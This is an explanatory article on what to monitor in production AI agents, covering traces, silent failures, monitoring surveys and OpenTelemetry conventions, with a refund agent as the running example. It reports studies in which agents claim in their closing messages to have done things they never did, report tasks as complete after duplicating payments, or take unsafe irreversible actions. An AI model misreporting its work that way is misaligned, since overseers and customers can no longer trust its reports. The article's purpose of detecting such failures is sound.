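# What to Monitor in Production AI Agents

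## How an agent run works and why ordinary monitoring misses its failures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a task. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model request, such as a database lookup, a payment or a web search. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request until the agent gives a final answer or stops. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and office work such as expense claims. They monitor runs using telemetry, the data a running system emits about what it does. Telemetry practices developed around web services, where trouble mostly means that something has crashed, slowed down or returned an error. An agent can give a customer the wrong answer without any of these happening.

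### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents share the outline:

1. A request arrives. The program around the model puts it into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model. This is a model call.
3. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call.
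4. If the model requested a tool, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The program calls the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats the cycle until a message comes back with no tool request in it. That message is the answer.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and no step checks whether the task is done. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the run would end the same way if the file did not exist.

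Every model call also rereads everything before it. Suppose the first prompt has *p* tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for) and each step adds *d* more. Then *n* model calls read *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With *p* = 3,000 and *d* = 500, four calls read 15,000 tokens and twenty calls read 155,000, so five times as many calls read about ten times as much input. Providers reduce the computation by caching. When the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, they can reuse their earlier work, and the computation then grows linearly with the number of calls instead of quadratically. But Bolin lists changing the available tools mid-conversation among the things that break the cache.

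### A refund agent and its trace

Take a support agent for an online shop that handles refund requests. It looks up an order, retrieves the refund policy, issues a refund and writes a reply that cites the policy. A customer wants her money back for a $60 kettle that arrived ten days ago, and the shop allows returns within thirty days of delivery. A good run looks like this:

- Run: refund request, order 4417 (success, 7.0 s)
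  - Model call: requests the order (success, 1.1 s)
  - Tool call: look up order (success, 0.2 s)
  - Model call: requests the policy (success, 1.2 s)
  - Tool call: retrieve refund policy (success, 0.3 s)
  - Model call: requests the refund (success, 1.4 s)
  - Tool call: issue refund of $60 (success, 0.8 s)
  - Model call: writes the reply, citing the policy (success, 2.0 s)

Each line is a span, a timed step with a name, a duration and some attributes, for which standard field names exist. The whole list is a trace, the linked record of one run, and the top line is its root span. These terms come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, whose *Observability primer* also defines logs and metrics. A log is a timestamped message from a component and need not belong to any particular request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of refund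 calls that failed in the last five minutes.

Metrics, traces and logs do different jobs. A metric is compact enough to watch all day and shows that something has changed across thousands of runs, but explaining a single run takes a trace. Logs hold the exact wording of errors and warnings, and are much more useful when they include the identifier of the trace they belong to. In August 2026 CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, published a practitioner's account of running agents in production that recommends alerting on metrics and debugging with traces. It also warns against putting a run's identifier in a metric's labels, because each new value creates another series for the metrics server to hold, and thousands of runs a day can crash it.

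### Four failures with every step green

Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* names four "golden signals" for large services: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). These signals catch some agent failures. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives sample logs from a refund workflow in which one agent passes along a field named "reason", but the refund interface requires "refund_reason_code". The interface rejects the request with an error code, which any error counter would record.

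The failure in their scheduling example is harder to detect. A user asks an agent to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels first and finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, because each did what the agent requested.

Google's chapter counts a response as an error if it returns HTTP 200, the web's success code, with the wrong content, and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect this. Agents make this existing blind spot larger because they choose their steps and wording anew for each request, which leaves no fixed output to compare them with. A click on "Add to Cart", by contrast, has one right result that a test can check for indefinitely.

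The refund agent can fail in at least four ways without a single red line in its trace.

An agent can cite the wrong policy even when the outcome is right. For example, the search returns last year's rules and the reply quotes a fourteen-day limit that no longer exists, but the customer is due the refund anyway. Retrieval succeeded only in that it returned a document. An old cached copy could cause the same error, and *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes agents that keep a low error rate while stale cached inputs degrade their decisions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support had scored as successes. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of those runs contained at least one violation, such as a misstated rule or a disallowed action. The standard is strict,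 as a single unanswered customer question disqualifies a run. GPT-5 graded the runs and was also one of the three models tested, which would be a serious concern if Cao and colleagues had not checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

An agent can make the same payment twice. The more familiar cause is a timeout, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the agent tries again. Some message systems also deliver a request a second time when they are unsure that the first copy arrived. The payment service then acts on both copies, but the agent receives only one success message. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested duplicate delivery in a sandbox of simulated services, and frontier models instructed to act exactly once ended with a duplicate in 74% of episodes. Across all the faults in the experiment, agents reported the task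 as complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. Refunds were safe in this sandbox because repeating a call to its refund tool had no further effect. Whether the kettle customer receives $60 or $120 therefore depends a good deal on how the shop built its own tool.

The agent can refuse a valid request, for example by counting the thirty days from the order date instead of the delivery date. Such a run has fewer spans than a good one and is faster and cheaper, so a rise in wrongful refusals would make the latency and cost charts look better. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 895 failed retail runs from a successor to the same benchmark. In 28% of them, the agent openly declined, handed the customer to a human or stopped to ask a question, so plain refusals made up roughly that share at most. In another 47%, the closing message claimed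 an action that the environment did not show, such as a return request that was never filed. If the agent never called the tool, the trace has no failed span and no error. Advani sorted the runs by matching phrases in the closing message, which is crude but agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

An agent can also get everything right at ten times the usual cost. For example, it might reread the order and the policy repeatedly, make twenty model calls instead of four, and then issue the correct refund with a correct reply. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. The most expensive run on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing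 and editing of the same files. Programming tasks run far longer than refunds, so these ratios may not carry over, but repeated work should still add cost without improving accuracy.

Unlike benchmarks, which use planted faults or known answers, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a live system. It documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal assistant with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. In one case, a bug saved an error page to a cache, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. No detector fired. Wu selected only incidents with a silent phase, so the passing tests partly reflect that selection, and the system's only operator also classified the incidents. The more informative finding is that about 70% of the failures were discovered when a person noticed something wrong in the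 output.

### The measures that follow

Each of these failures calls for a comparison that latency and error counts leave out.

Measuring output quality requires comparing the agent's decision with the order and the policy, and its reply with the payment record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evidence needs a separate metric, because an agent may give a customer the refund they were owed and still cite a rule that does not exist. This metric should measure whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

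The double payment is a failure of tool behaviour, which covers the calls the agent made, their arguments, and how many of them took effect. Cost has to include failed runs and be divided by the number of successful outcomes, because otherwise an agent that turns everybody away looks inexpensive.

A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can stop, change or flag an input, an output or an action. Guardrails can prevent failures, but they can also cause them. A rule against a second refund on the same order could stop the double payment, while a rule with too tight a limit would refuse valid requests. A count of how often a guardrail fires therefore means little without a count of how often it was right.

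A monitor that reads only finished runs also detects mistakes too late to prevent actions that can't be undone, such as a payment leaving an account. Wang and colleagues planted mistakes in small workflows, including order updates that leave a permanent record. When repair began only after the run had ended, 99% of runs reached the correct final state, but only 50% had avoided an unsafe action on the way. With a monitor that could interrupt the run, the second figure rose to 87.5%. The test used 96 samples with artificial faults, and real anomalies will be harder to spot.

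Each run needs a version record, a list of everything that shaped it and can change, such as the model, the prompt, the policy documents and the grader. If refusals double in a week, a change to any of these may be the cause. Without a version record, nobody can trace drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour or results, to its source.

The other is controlled access to content. To check a citation, a reviewer needs the text, and the text of a refund conversation holds names, addresses and sometimes card details. CNCF's practitioners strip sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them, because they expect people to search those records during every incident. A shop can let all its engineers see durations, counts and statuses, and keep the conversations in a separate store that few people can open.

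### Tests before release and monitoring in use

Teams can also run most of these comparisons before customers use the agent. In Anthropic's example of a test for a support agent, a simulated customer asks for a refund. Graders check that the ticket was resolved and the refund was issued, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, based its explanation on the policy it retrieved, and finished within ten turns. A team can repeat the test after every change. It also has to run the test several times on each version, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

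Production monitoring covers situations that nobody thought to test, but it finds failures after the customer does, and usually without an answer key. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same checks in testing and production, so that a gap between the two scores is itself a signal. This works well for checks that need no answer key, such as whether a reply contains a citation, but less well for those that do, such as whether a refund was due.

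Good tests can also weaken monitoring. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a team that trusts its test scores enough to release changes to a support agent based on them. The team then measures real effects only for the few changes it still tests in live experiments. If high scores stop predicting whether customers' problems get resolved, the data from those experiments can look exactly the same as before. The paper proposes also running live experiments on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise be released directly. For the refund agent, the team would first give some approved prompt changes to only half of the customers, then compare how many refunds were correct in each half.

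## What teams monitor now: surveys and interviews

Few companies publish how they monitor their agents, so most of what outsiders know comes from asking the people who build them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt, drawing on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses gathered between April and November 2025. Companies that sell monitoring software have run bigger surveys with more questions about tracing and cost, but these companies profit if readers decide they need more monitoring.

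### Who answered

The 20 interviews covered 14 agents in full production and six in late pilots. Pan and colleagues looked for interviewees first at large technology companies in their own network, then worked outwards. They distributed the survey through agent-building events, an online course and social media. Only 86 of the 306 respondents said their agent was in production or in a pilot. The main survey results come from those 86, or fewer for some questions, since almost every question was optional. The abstract of the later conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the survey size as 86, which is fairer than 306.

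This design mostly leaves out failed agents. If a team gave up on its agent because nobody could tell when it was wrong, its answers are not among the 86. An appendix adds prototypes and retired systems, and human checking is somewhat less common when they are included. But they add only 16 answers on that question, and most prototypes are unfinished rather than failed. So the study shows what teams with a working agent do, but not whether teams whose agents failed did anything different.

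### People, judges and rules

The study's best-known result is that 74% of deployed agents rely on human checking, against 52% for automated judges (language models that grade an agent's output) and 42% for fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, 23 of whom reported human checking. They weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly lie between 57% and 86%. The lead over automated judges is also uncertain. Twelve people reported both methods, 11 only human checking and four only judges. If the two methods were equally common, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to four about one time in eight.

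The wording of the survey question also matters, because it doesn't fully support the abstract's phrase "depend primarily on human evaluation." Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their agent's quality, and the human group included expert review, crowdsourced ratings, deliberate attempts to break the agent, and users checking citations. A shop whose customers check the linked refund policy could tick a human method without employing any reviewers. The automated-judge group was just as broad and could include teams that only compare several answers from the same model. The interviews are better evidence because they describe actual arrangements, such as engineers who carry out an agent's recommendations themselves.

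Another much-quoted figure is that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person steps in. This is evidence that runs were short in 2025, but not that anyone was supervising them. The 60 people who answered reported how many steps can pass before the agent needs input from its user, and a user can be a customer. The refund agent makes four model calls and three tool calls before its customer can reply, so it would count towards the 68% even though nobody at the shop sees the refund before the money leaves.

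Every interviewed team that used an automated judge paired it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Pan and colleagues saw this process at a team that automates insurance approvals and at one that assists cloud engineers.

An example with invented numbers for the refund agent shows why the random share is necessary. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 replies a day and the judge doubts 80 of them. Staff read all 80 and find 24 wrong. They also read 46 of the other 920, chosen at random, and find two wrong. At that rate, about 40 of the 920 are wrong, so the day's estimate is 64 errors, or 6.4%. Without the random sample, the shop would know about the 24 errors but not that there were about 40 more. Dividing the errors found by the replies read would give 21%, which is too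 high because most of those replies were ones the judge already doubted. The sample is also small. Two errors in 46 are compatible with a true error rate among the 920 anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, so the shop would have to pool weeks of samples to notice a modest change.

Experts can also judge only what can be known at the time. A team can check a coding agent's work within minutes by compiling the code and running the tests. The insurance team learned of mistakes well after the run, through financial losses and delayed approvals for patients. If a refund agent pays twice, the error appears in the payment records the same day, but a customer it wrongly refused may not complain for three weeks, if at all. By then the team may have changed the prompt twice, so the complaint would concern an earlier version of the agent.

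Tests could fill some of this gap, but 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated list of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and production monitoring. Teams in regulated fields had little public data to build on, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Four of the five teams that built a set assembled it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, which is a good reason to keep traces even when nobody has time to read them.

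Keeping logs has its own risk, since 69% of the agents in the survey (20 of 29 answers) retrieve confidential data. Interviewed teams mentioned contracts that forbid model providers to train on their data, but these contracts don't limit which employees can open the logs.

### More recording than judging

LangChain, which sells tracing and evaluation software, covers tracing in more detail in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey. The survey received 1,340 responses in late 2025, 63% from the technology industry and about half from companies with fewer than 100 people. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability, meaning they could see from telemetry what a system was doing. This category is loose and might include teams with only a latency chart. The 71.5% who could inspect individual steps and tool calls is a more useful figure. Only 44.8% ran online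 evaluation, which means scoring real runs as they come in.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of these teams could open the trace of a bad refund but had no regular scoring to identify which trace to open. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another vendor survey, similarly found that most enterprises had built their own accuracy checks, which often lacked real-time coverage.

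LangChain's survey results are hard to compare with Pan and colleagues'. LangChain asked about human review and automated judges by name, whereas Pan and colleagues grouped several methods under each heading, and LangChain's percentages seem to cover only organisations that run evaluations. LangChain reports 53.3% for automated judges, close to Pan and colleagues' 52%, and 59.8% for human review, which is lower than their figure.

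"In production" means different things in different surveys. LangChain found that 57% of respondents had agents in production. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* counts projects instead, with 50% in limited production and 23% in mature use across a company. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports that nearly half of the 260 engineers and architects surveyed ran agents in full production and another 39% in limited production. The survey's headline finding is that two-thirds of organisations shipped agents before they were ready to support them. Dynatrace and Monte Carlo both sell monitoring products.

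The largest sample comes from Splunk, also a monitoring vendor, which surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output, yet 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers. The first question concerned agents that diagnose outages and the second concerned AI more generally, so the two answers don't quite contradict each other. Still, it is easy to claim in a survey that you can catch invented answers, and a team that never measures quality will not find out how many it missed.

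The survey figures on cost are mostly about the cost of monitoring. Half of Splunk's respondents had received a surprise telemetry bill within the year. Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, a vendor survey of more than 500 IT decision-makers about software in general, found that 67% had unexpected monitoring costs. Neither figure measures how many teams know what it costs them to have an agent process a refund correctly. Pan and colleagues' interviewees considered the cost of running their agents negligible compared with the wages of the doctors and engineers whose time the agents save. The margin is much thinner for a shop whose agent replaces a few minutes of a support clerk's work.

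None of these findings shows that monitoring works. Pan and colleagues asked which methods gave teams confidence, not how many wrong answers those methods caught. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) uses activity on the company's own platform instead of opinions. It found that companies using evaluation tools, which Databricks sells, get nearly six times as many AI projects into production. But the ratio could be just as large if the tools did nothing, because a company with 60 projects has more reason to buy such a tool than a company with ten, and more staff to run it.

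### Why scores don't turn into fixes

Teams that measure quality often cannot find the cause of bad answers. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build products based on language models, not all of which are agents. Many could see that answers were bad but could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model caused the problem. When the refund agent quotes the wrong time limit, its quality score drops by the same amount whether the search returned last year's policy or the model misread this year's. A trace that identifies the retrieved document would quickly show which error occurred, so tracing and scoring are much more useful together.

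The same interviewees often relied on "vibe checks", reading some outputs and judging them by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a sensible adaptation to unpredictable software. I would not rely on a vibe check to catch a double payment, but it can catch a rude or confusing reply that nobody has written a rule for.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects difficulties of this kind for NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A wrongly refused refund is a functionality problem, a payment service that keeps timing out is an operations problem, and a reply the customer can't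 understand is a human factors problem.

The difficulties Rao and colleagues list include detecting drift and keeping logs across distributed infrastructure. The refund agent has a small version of the logging problem, since the model may run at one company, the policy search at the shop and the payment at a processor, each with its own records. Rao and colleagues also leave open who should monitor, how often, and how to divide the work between automated and human-validated checks. Their method can't show how common each problem is, because participants raised whatever was on their minds. Splunk's survey gives a rough idea of how common one of them is, with 38% of respondents saying their organisation had not decided who owns a misbehaving agent.

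### How much people still check

Newer evidence on human checking than the 2025 figures is mixed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 140 people by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live based only on automated test results. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

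Company policy rarely changes that much in a month. Plumb notes that the difference is statistically significant and that a similar shift appears among final purchasing decision-makers. But each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members, and a significance test can't correct for that. The question was also about changes to production systems, not an agent's individual actions. A company could require human approval for every new prompt and still let the agent pay out refunds unsupervised.

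Respondents have reason to be cautious. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or another language-model feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. In VentureBeat's June survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, the figure was 50%, and only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what agents did instead of self-reports. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review that happened later in a customer's system. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering. The 73% is close to Pan and colleagues' 74% only by coincidence,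 because their figure is a share of 31 people, not of tool calls.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, shows that supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. This approach suits coding, where a programmer can usually revert a change, much better than issuing refunds, which are harder to reverse.

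The longest runs have also grown longer. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The ten-step limit is therefore probably the most outdated of the 2025 results.

Outside the technology industry, people still tend to make the final decision. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviewed deployments in November 2026 and warned that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. At Duke Energy, engineers review the grid simulations that agents coordinate. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. If nobody intervenes earlier, at least 70 steps come before that human check. A reviewer who doubts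 a number in the memo needs the trace to find which agent produced it.

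## What a trace should record: the telemetry specifications

A reviewer can use only what a trace was set up to record. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt to standardize what that should be. They name the steps of an agent run and the fields that describe each step. Without shared names, every framework invents its own, and a team that changes frameworks has to rebuild its charts and alerts.

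### The refund run in standard fields

Four kinds of span cover the refund agent's work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent`, which covers the whole run. A `chat` span covers one model call, an `execute_tool` span one tool call, and a `retrieval` span one search of a document store. With invented values, the kettle refund looks like this:

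| Span | Main fields |
|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | agent version `2026-11-30`, conversation `conv_88` |
| `chat shop-model` | requested model `shop-model`, responding model `shop-model-1015`, finish reason `tool_call` |
| `execute_tool look_up_order` | tool-call identifier `call_1` |
| `chat shop-model` | same models, finish reason `tool_call` |
| `execute_tool get_policy` | tool-call identifier `call_2` |
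| `retrieval refund-policies`, inside `get_policy` | data source `refund-policies` |
| `chat shop-model` | same models, finish reason `tool_call` |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | tool-call identifier `call_3` |
| `chat shop-model` | same models, finish reason `stop` |

The policy search takes up two rows because the model requests a tool and the tool then runs a search.

A trace should record the requested model and the responding model separately, because teams often request a model by a short name and the provider answers with a dated version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the example of a request for `gpt-4` answered by `gpt-4-0613`. If wrongful refusals rise the day after the responding model changes, the team can start by investigating that change. The field won't show changes the provider makes without renaming the model.

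The conversation identifier links separate runs. If the agent refuses a customer's request in the morning and the customer writes back in the afternoon, the second message starts a new trace. Tracing libraries should fill in this field when the identifier is available to them, but a company that keeps its chat history in its own database will probably have to add it.

The tool-call identifier links a model's request to its execution and result, which helps explain why a refund was paid twice. Two `issue_refund` spans with different identifiers mean that the model requested the refund twice, so the prompt or the model needs to change. Two spans with the same identifier suggest that the program around the model retried a single request, in which case the retry code needs to change.

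Engineers easily misread the finish reason. `stop` means only that the model ended its message normally, whether the reply was correct or promised a refund that nobody issued. `length` is more informative because it means the model reached its token limit, so the customer may have received a reply that was cut off mid-sentence.

The error type is a short category such as `timeout`, and appears only when the operation ends in an error. If the payment service returns a success code with the message "refund declined", the span has no error type unless the tool's code raises an error.

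The only fields OpenTelemetry's conventions require on every model call are the operation and the provider. They also require the requested model and the conversation identifier when these are available, and recommend the responding model and the finish reason. The text of prompts and replies is optional because of privacy and size. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its traces follow the conventions even if they omit the field needed to explain an incident.

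### Crossing to the tool server

The refund tool may well run in a separate program that the agent reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. That program emits its own spans, and they join the agent's trace only if the agent sends the trace's identity along with the request. The usual carrier is `traceparent`, a short string from a web standard called W3C Trace Context. It holds the identifier of the trace, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag for whether the caller is keeping the trace. In the refund run it travels like this:

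1. The agent opens the `issue_refund` span.
2. The agent's MCP client writes the `traceparent` string into the metadata of its message to the tool server.
3. The tool server reads the string and opens its own span in the same trace, as a child of `issue_refund`.
4. The tool server calls the payment processor over the web and passes the trace identifier on in an HTTP header, with its own span as the new parent.

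In step 2, the string goes inside the message because an MCP server can also run on the same machine and exchange messages over a local pipe, which has no headers.

Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent program that emits both `gen_ai` spans and matching `mcp` spans, and passes `traceparent` along so that the whole run appears as one connected tree. With Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the program behind Claude Code, the trace can also break earlier, between the application and the agent it starts, because the two run as separate processes. The SDK passes the `traceparent` string to the agent in an environment variable, and the agent passes it on to every shell command it runs.

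If any program along the way drops the string, the next one starts a new trace. Suppose the tool server's first request to the payment processor times out, the server retries, and both payments go through. The agent's trace shows a single refund call that succeeded in 0.8 seconds. The tool server's trace shows both payments, but someone reading the agent's trace has no reason to look for it. An engineer who does look has to match the two traces by clock time and amount, which becomes guesswork when there are many payments.

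A trace can lose part of its tree in a similar way when an agent delegates to other agents. According to LangChain's documentation, its wrapper for tracing Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers, records only the top-level events of a session. Subagents' work arrives on a separate event stream that the wrapper doesn't yet support. A reader who didn't know about the subagents couldn't tell from the trace that their steps were missing.

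### Attaching a verdict to a run

Nothing in the table above records whether the refund was correct. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for this, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which contains the name of the measure, a numeric score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a written explanation. For the reply that quotes last year's fourteen-day limit, an automated judge might record the measure `citation_support`, a score of 0, the label "fail" and the explanation "policy allows thirty days".

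The evaluation event should attach to the span it evaluates. If the grader doesn't have that span's identifier, it can use the response identifier the provider gave to the model's message. A verdict can therefore be added long after the run. If a customer complains three weeks after the agent wrongly refused them, a clerk who upholds the complaint can still mark the original run as a failure, provided the shop stored the identifier and still has the trace.

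A team also has to decide which span should get the verdict. A score based only on the final reply belongs on the last model call, while a check against the payment record covers the whole run and belongs on `invoke_agent`. If a team mixes the two, its average score will combine writing quality with refund accuracy. The event's main fields don't identify the judge, so a team that changes its grading model should record that too. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter judge will look like a decline in the agent's performance.

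### Deciding which traces to keep

Storing every trace gets expensive at high volume, so many teams keep a sample. With head sampling, the cheaper method, the program decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. It picks, say, 5% of runs at random and passes the decision along in a flag in the `traceparent` header, so every service keeps or drops the same runs.

Head sampling works badly for rare failures. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and pays twice in one of every 2,000 runs, or about 15 times a month. If the shop samples 5% of traces, the chance that it keeps none of those 15 is 0.95^15, or 46%.

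Better sampling rules at the start of a run wouldn't help much, because the outcome isn't known yet. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that a tracing library should set when a span opens, in case the sampler needs them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These all describe the request. The list also leaves out the agent's version, so a team that wants to keep more traces from a new release has to set that field in its own code when the span opens.

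Tail sampling decides which traces to keep after the run has ended. A collector, a program that receives spans on their way to storage, holds all the spans of a trace in memory and then applies rules to the whole trace. The shop could keep every trace that contains an error, more than one `issue_refund` span or more than ten model calls, plus a random 5% of the rest. This would catch every double payment in which the agent called `issue_refund` twice.

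Tail sampling takes more resources to run, since the collector has to hold every span until it decides which traces to keep, and all the spans of one trace have to reach the same collector. OpenTelemetry's collector waits 30 seconds by default, which is long enough for a seven-second refund but not for a run that pauses an hour for a manager's approval. If broken trace context puts the tool server's spans in a separate trace, the collector applies its sampling rules to each half separately and may keep only the less useful one. With head sampling at 5% applied independently on each side, both halves are kept in only one run out of 400.

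Tail sampling also depends on rules that can identify a failure from its spans. A wrongful refusal has no error and fewer steps than usual. The shop could keep every run that ended without a refund, but most of those may be correct refusals. A rule based on a judge's verdict would be better, but the verdict often arrives after the collector has kept or dropped the trace. Only the random 5% sample can therefore capture kinds of failure that nobody has written a rule for.

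The kept traces overrepresent suspicious runs, as did the replies that staff reviewed in the earlier example, so they don't give a fair error rate on their own. The shop can correct for this by counting each randomly kept trace as 20 runs and each flagged trace as one, or it can calculate its rates from metrics, which cover every run.

At 1,000 runs a day, the refund agent produces roughly 9,000 spans, few enough to keep in full. A shop of this size would do better to postpone sampling and set a date for deleting old traces. Sampling becomes worthwhile at much higher volumes, or when the shop stores the full text of long conversations.

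### Identifiers and metric labels

Metrics need little storage at any volume as long as their labels have few possible values. A label is a field that splits a metric into separate series. The maximum number of series is the number of values for each label, multiplied together. If the shop counts tool calls by tool (three values), success or failure (two), agent version (four) and responding model (two), it has at most 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 series.

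Adding the order number would create at least three new series for every order, one per tool. At 1,000 orders a day, that comes to at least 90,000 series a month, growth of the kind CNCF's practitioners warned about. Nearly every series would contain a single call, which can't show a trend. Order numbers, run identifiers and conversation identifiers belong in spans, where each is one more value in a record that the shop stores anyway. OpenTelemetry applies the same reasoning to errors. Its error type should come from a small set of categories, so it should not include the order number in "refund failed for order 4417".

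Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code describes settings that remove attributes from metrics, which limits the number of series but makes breakdowns less detailed. One of these settings, which turns off the session identifier for metrics, also removes it from spans, according to Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation. Engineers need the identifier on spans to put the calls of one session on a single timeline.

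### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry set up its working group on generative AI in April 2024 to standardise the tracing of model calls. By May 2026, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the scope had grown to six layers, including agents, MCP calls and quality evaluation. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository so they could change on their own schedule. As of August 21, the repository still marked them "Development" and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Ecosyste.ms' index entry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, listed 123 open issues for the conventions in May, which mostly shows that people are still arguing about the details.

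"Development" status means that field names can change, and some already have. OpenTelemetry renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. To avoid breaking existing charts, it specified that tracing libraries following version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names unless the user switches to the new ones. As a result, two services can both follow the conventions but use different field names. If the refund agent's library emits the old provider field and the shipping agent's library emits the new one, a chart that filters on the new field will leave out the refund agent. A shop should pin the version of its tracing library, record that version, and check its charts after every upgrade.

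### Anthropic's trace export

Platforms have adopted the conventions without waiting for a release. Anthropic launched trace export in beta on October 14, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The feature covers Claude Managed Agents and requests to the Messages API, through which programs send prompts to Claude. Anthropic's code libraries emit spans in seven programming languages. Customers can also receive spans from Anthropic's servers by entering a destination in the Claude Console, the company's settings site. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) states that the traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions so that data from Claude and other providers works in the same tools.

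The code libraries and the servers record different steps, according to Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies. Anthropic's servers record the tools that run there, such as web search, but not the tools that run on the customer's side. The library in the customer's program records a tool only if it runs on the customer's side and the library's own tool runner executes it. If both are switched on, their spans appear in one trace.

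This difference matters for the refund agent because the order lookup and the refund both run on the shop's side. With server tracing alone, the trace would contain the model's request for a refund but no span for the refund itself. If the shop runs its tools from its own loop instead of Anthropic's tool runner, it will probably have to write the spans for the lookup and the refund itself. A shop that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry gets only the library's spans. Both kinds of tracing are worth turning on where they are available.

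The Agent SDK also exports OpenTelemetry traces, but Anthropic names the spans `claude_code.llm_request` and `claude_code.tool`. A chart that counts `execute_tool` spans would miss every tool call from an agent built with the SDK, even though its traces arrive in the same place.

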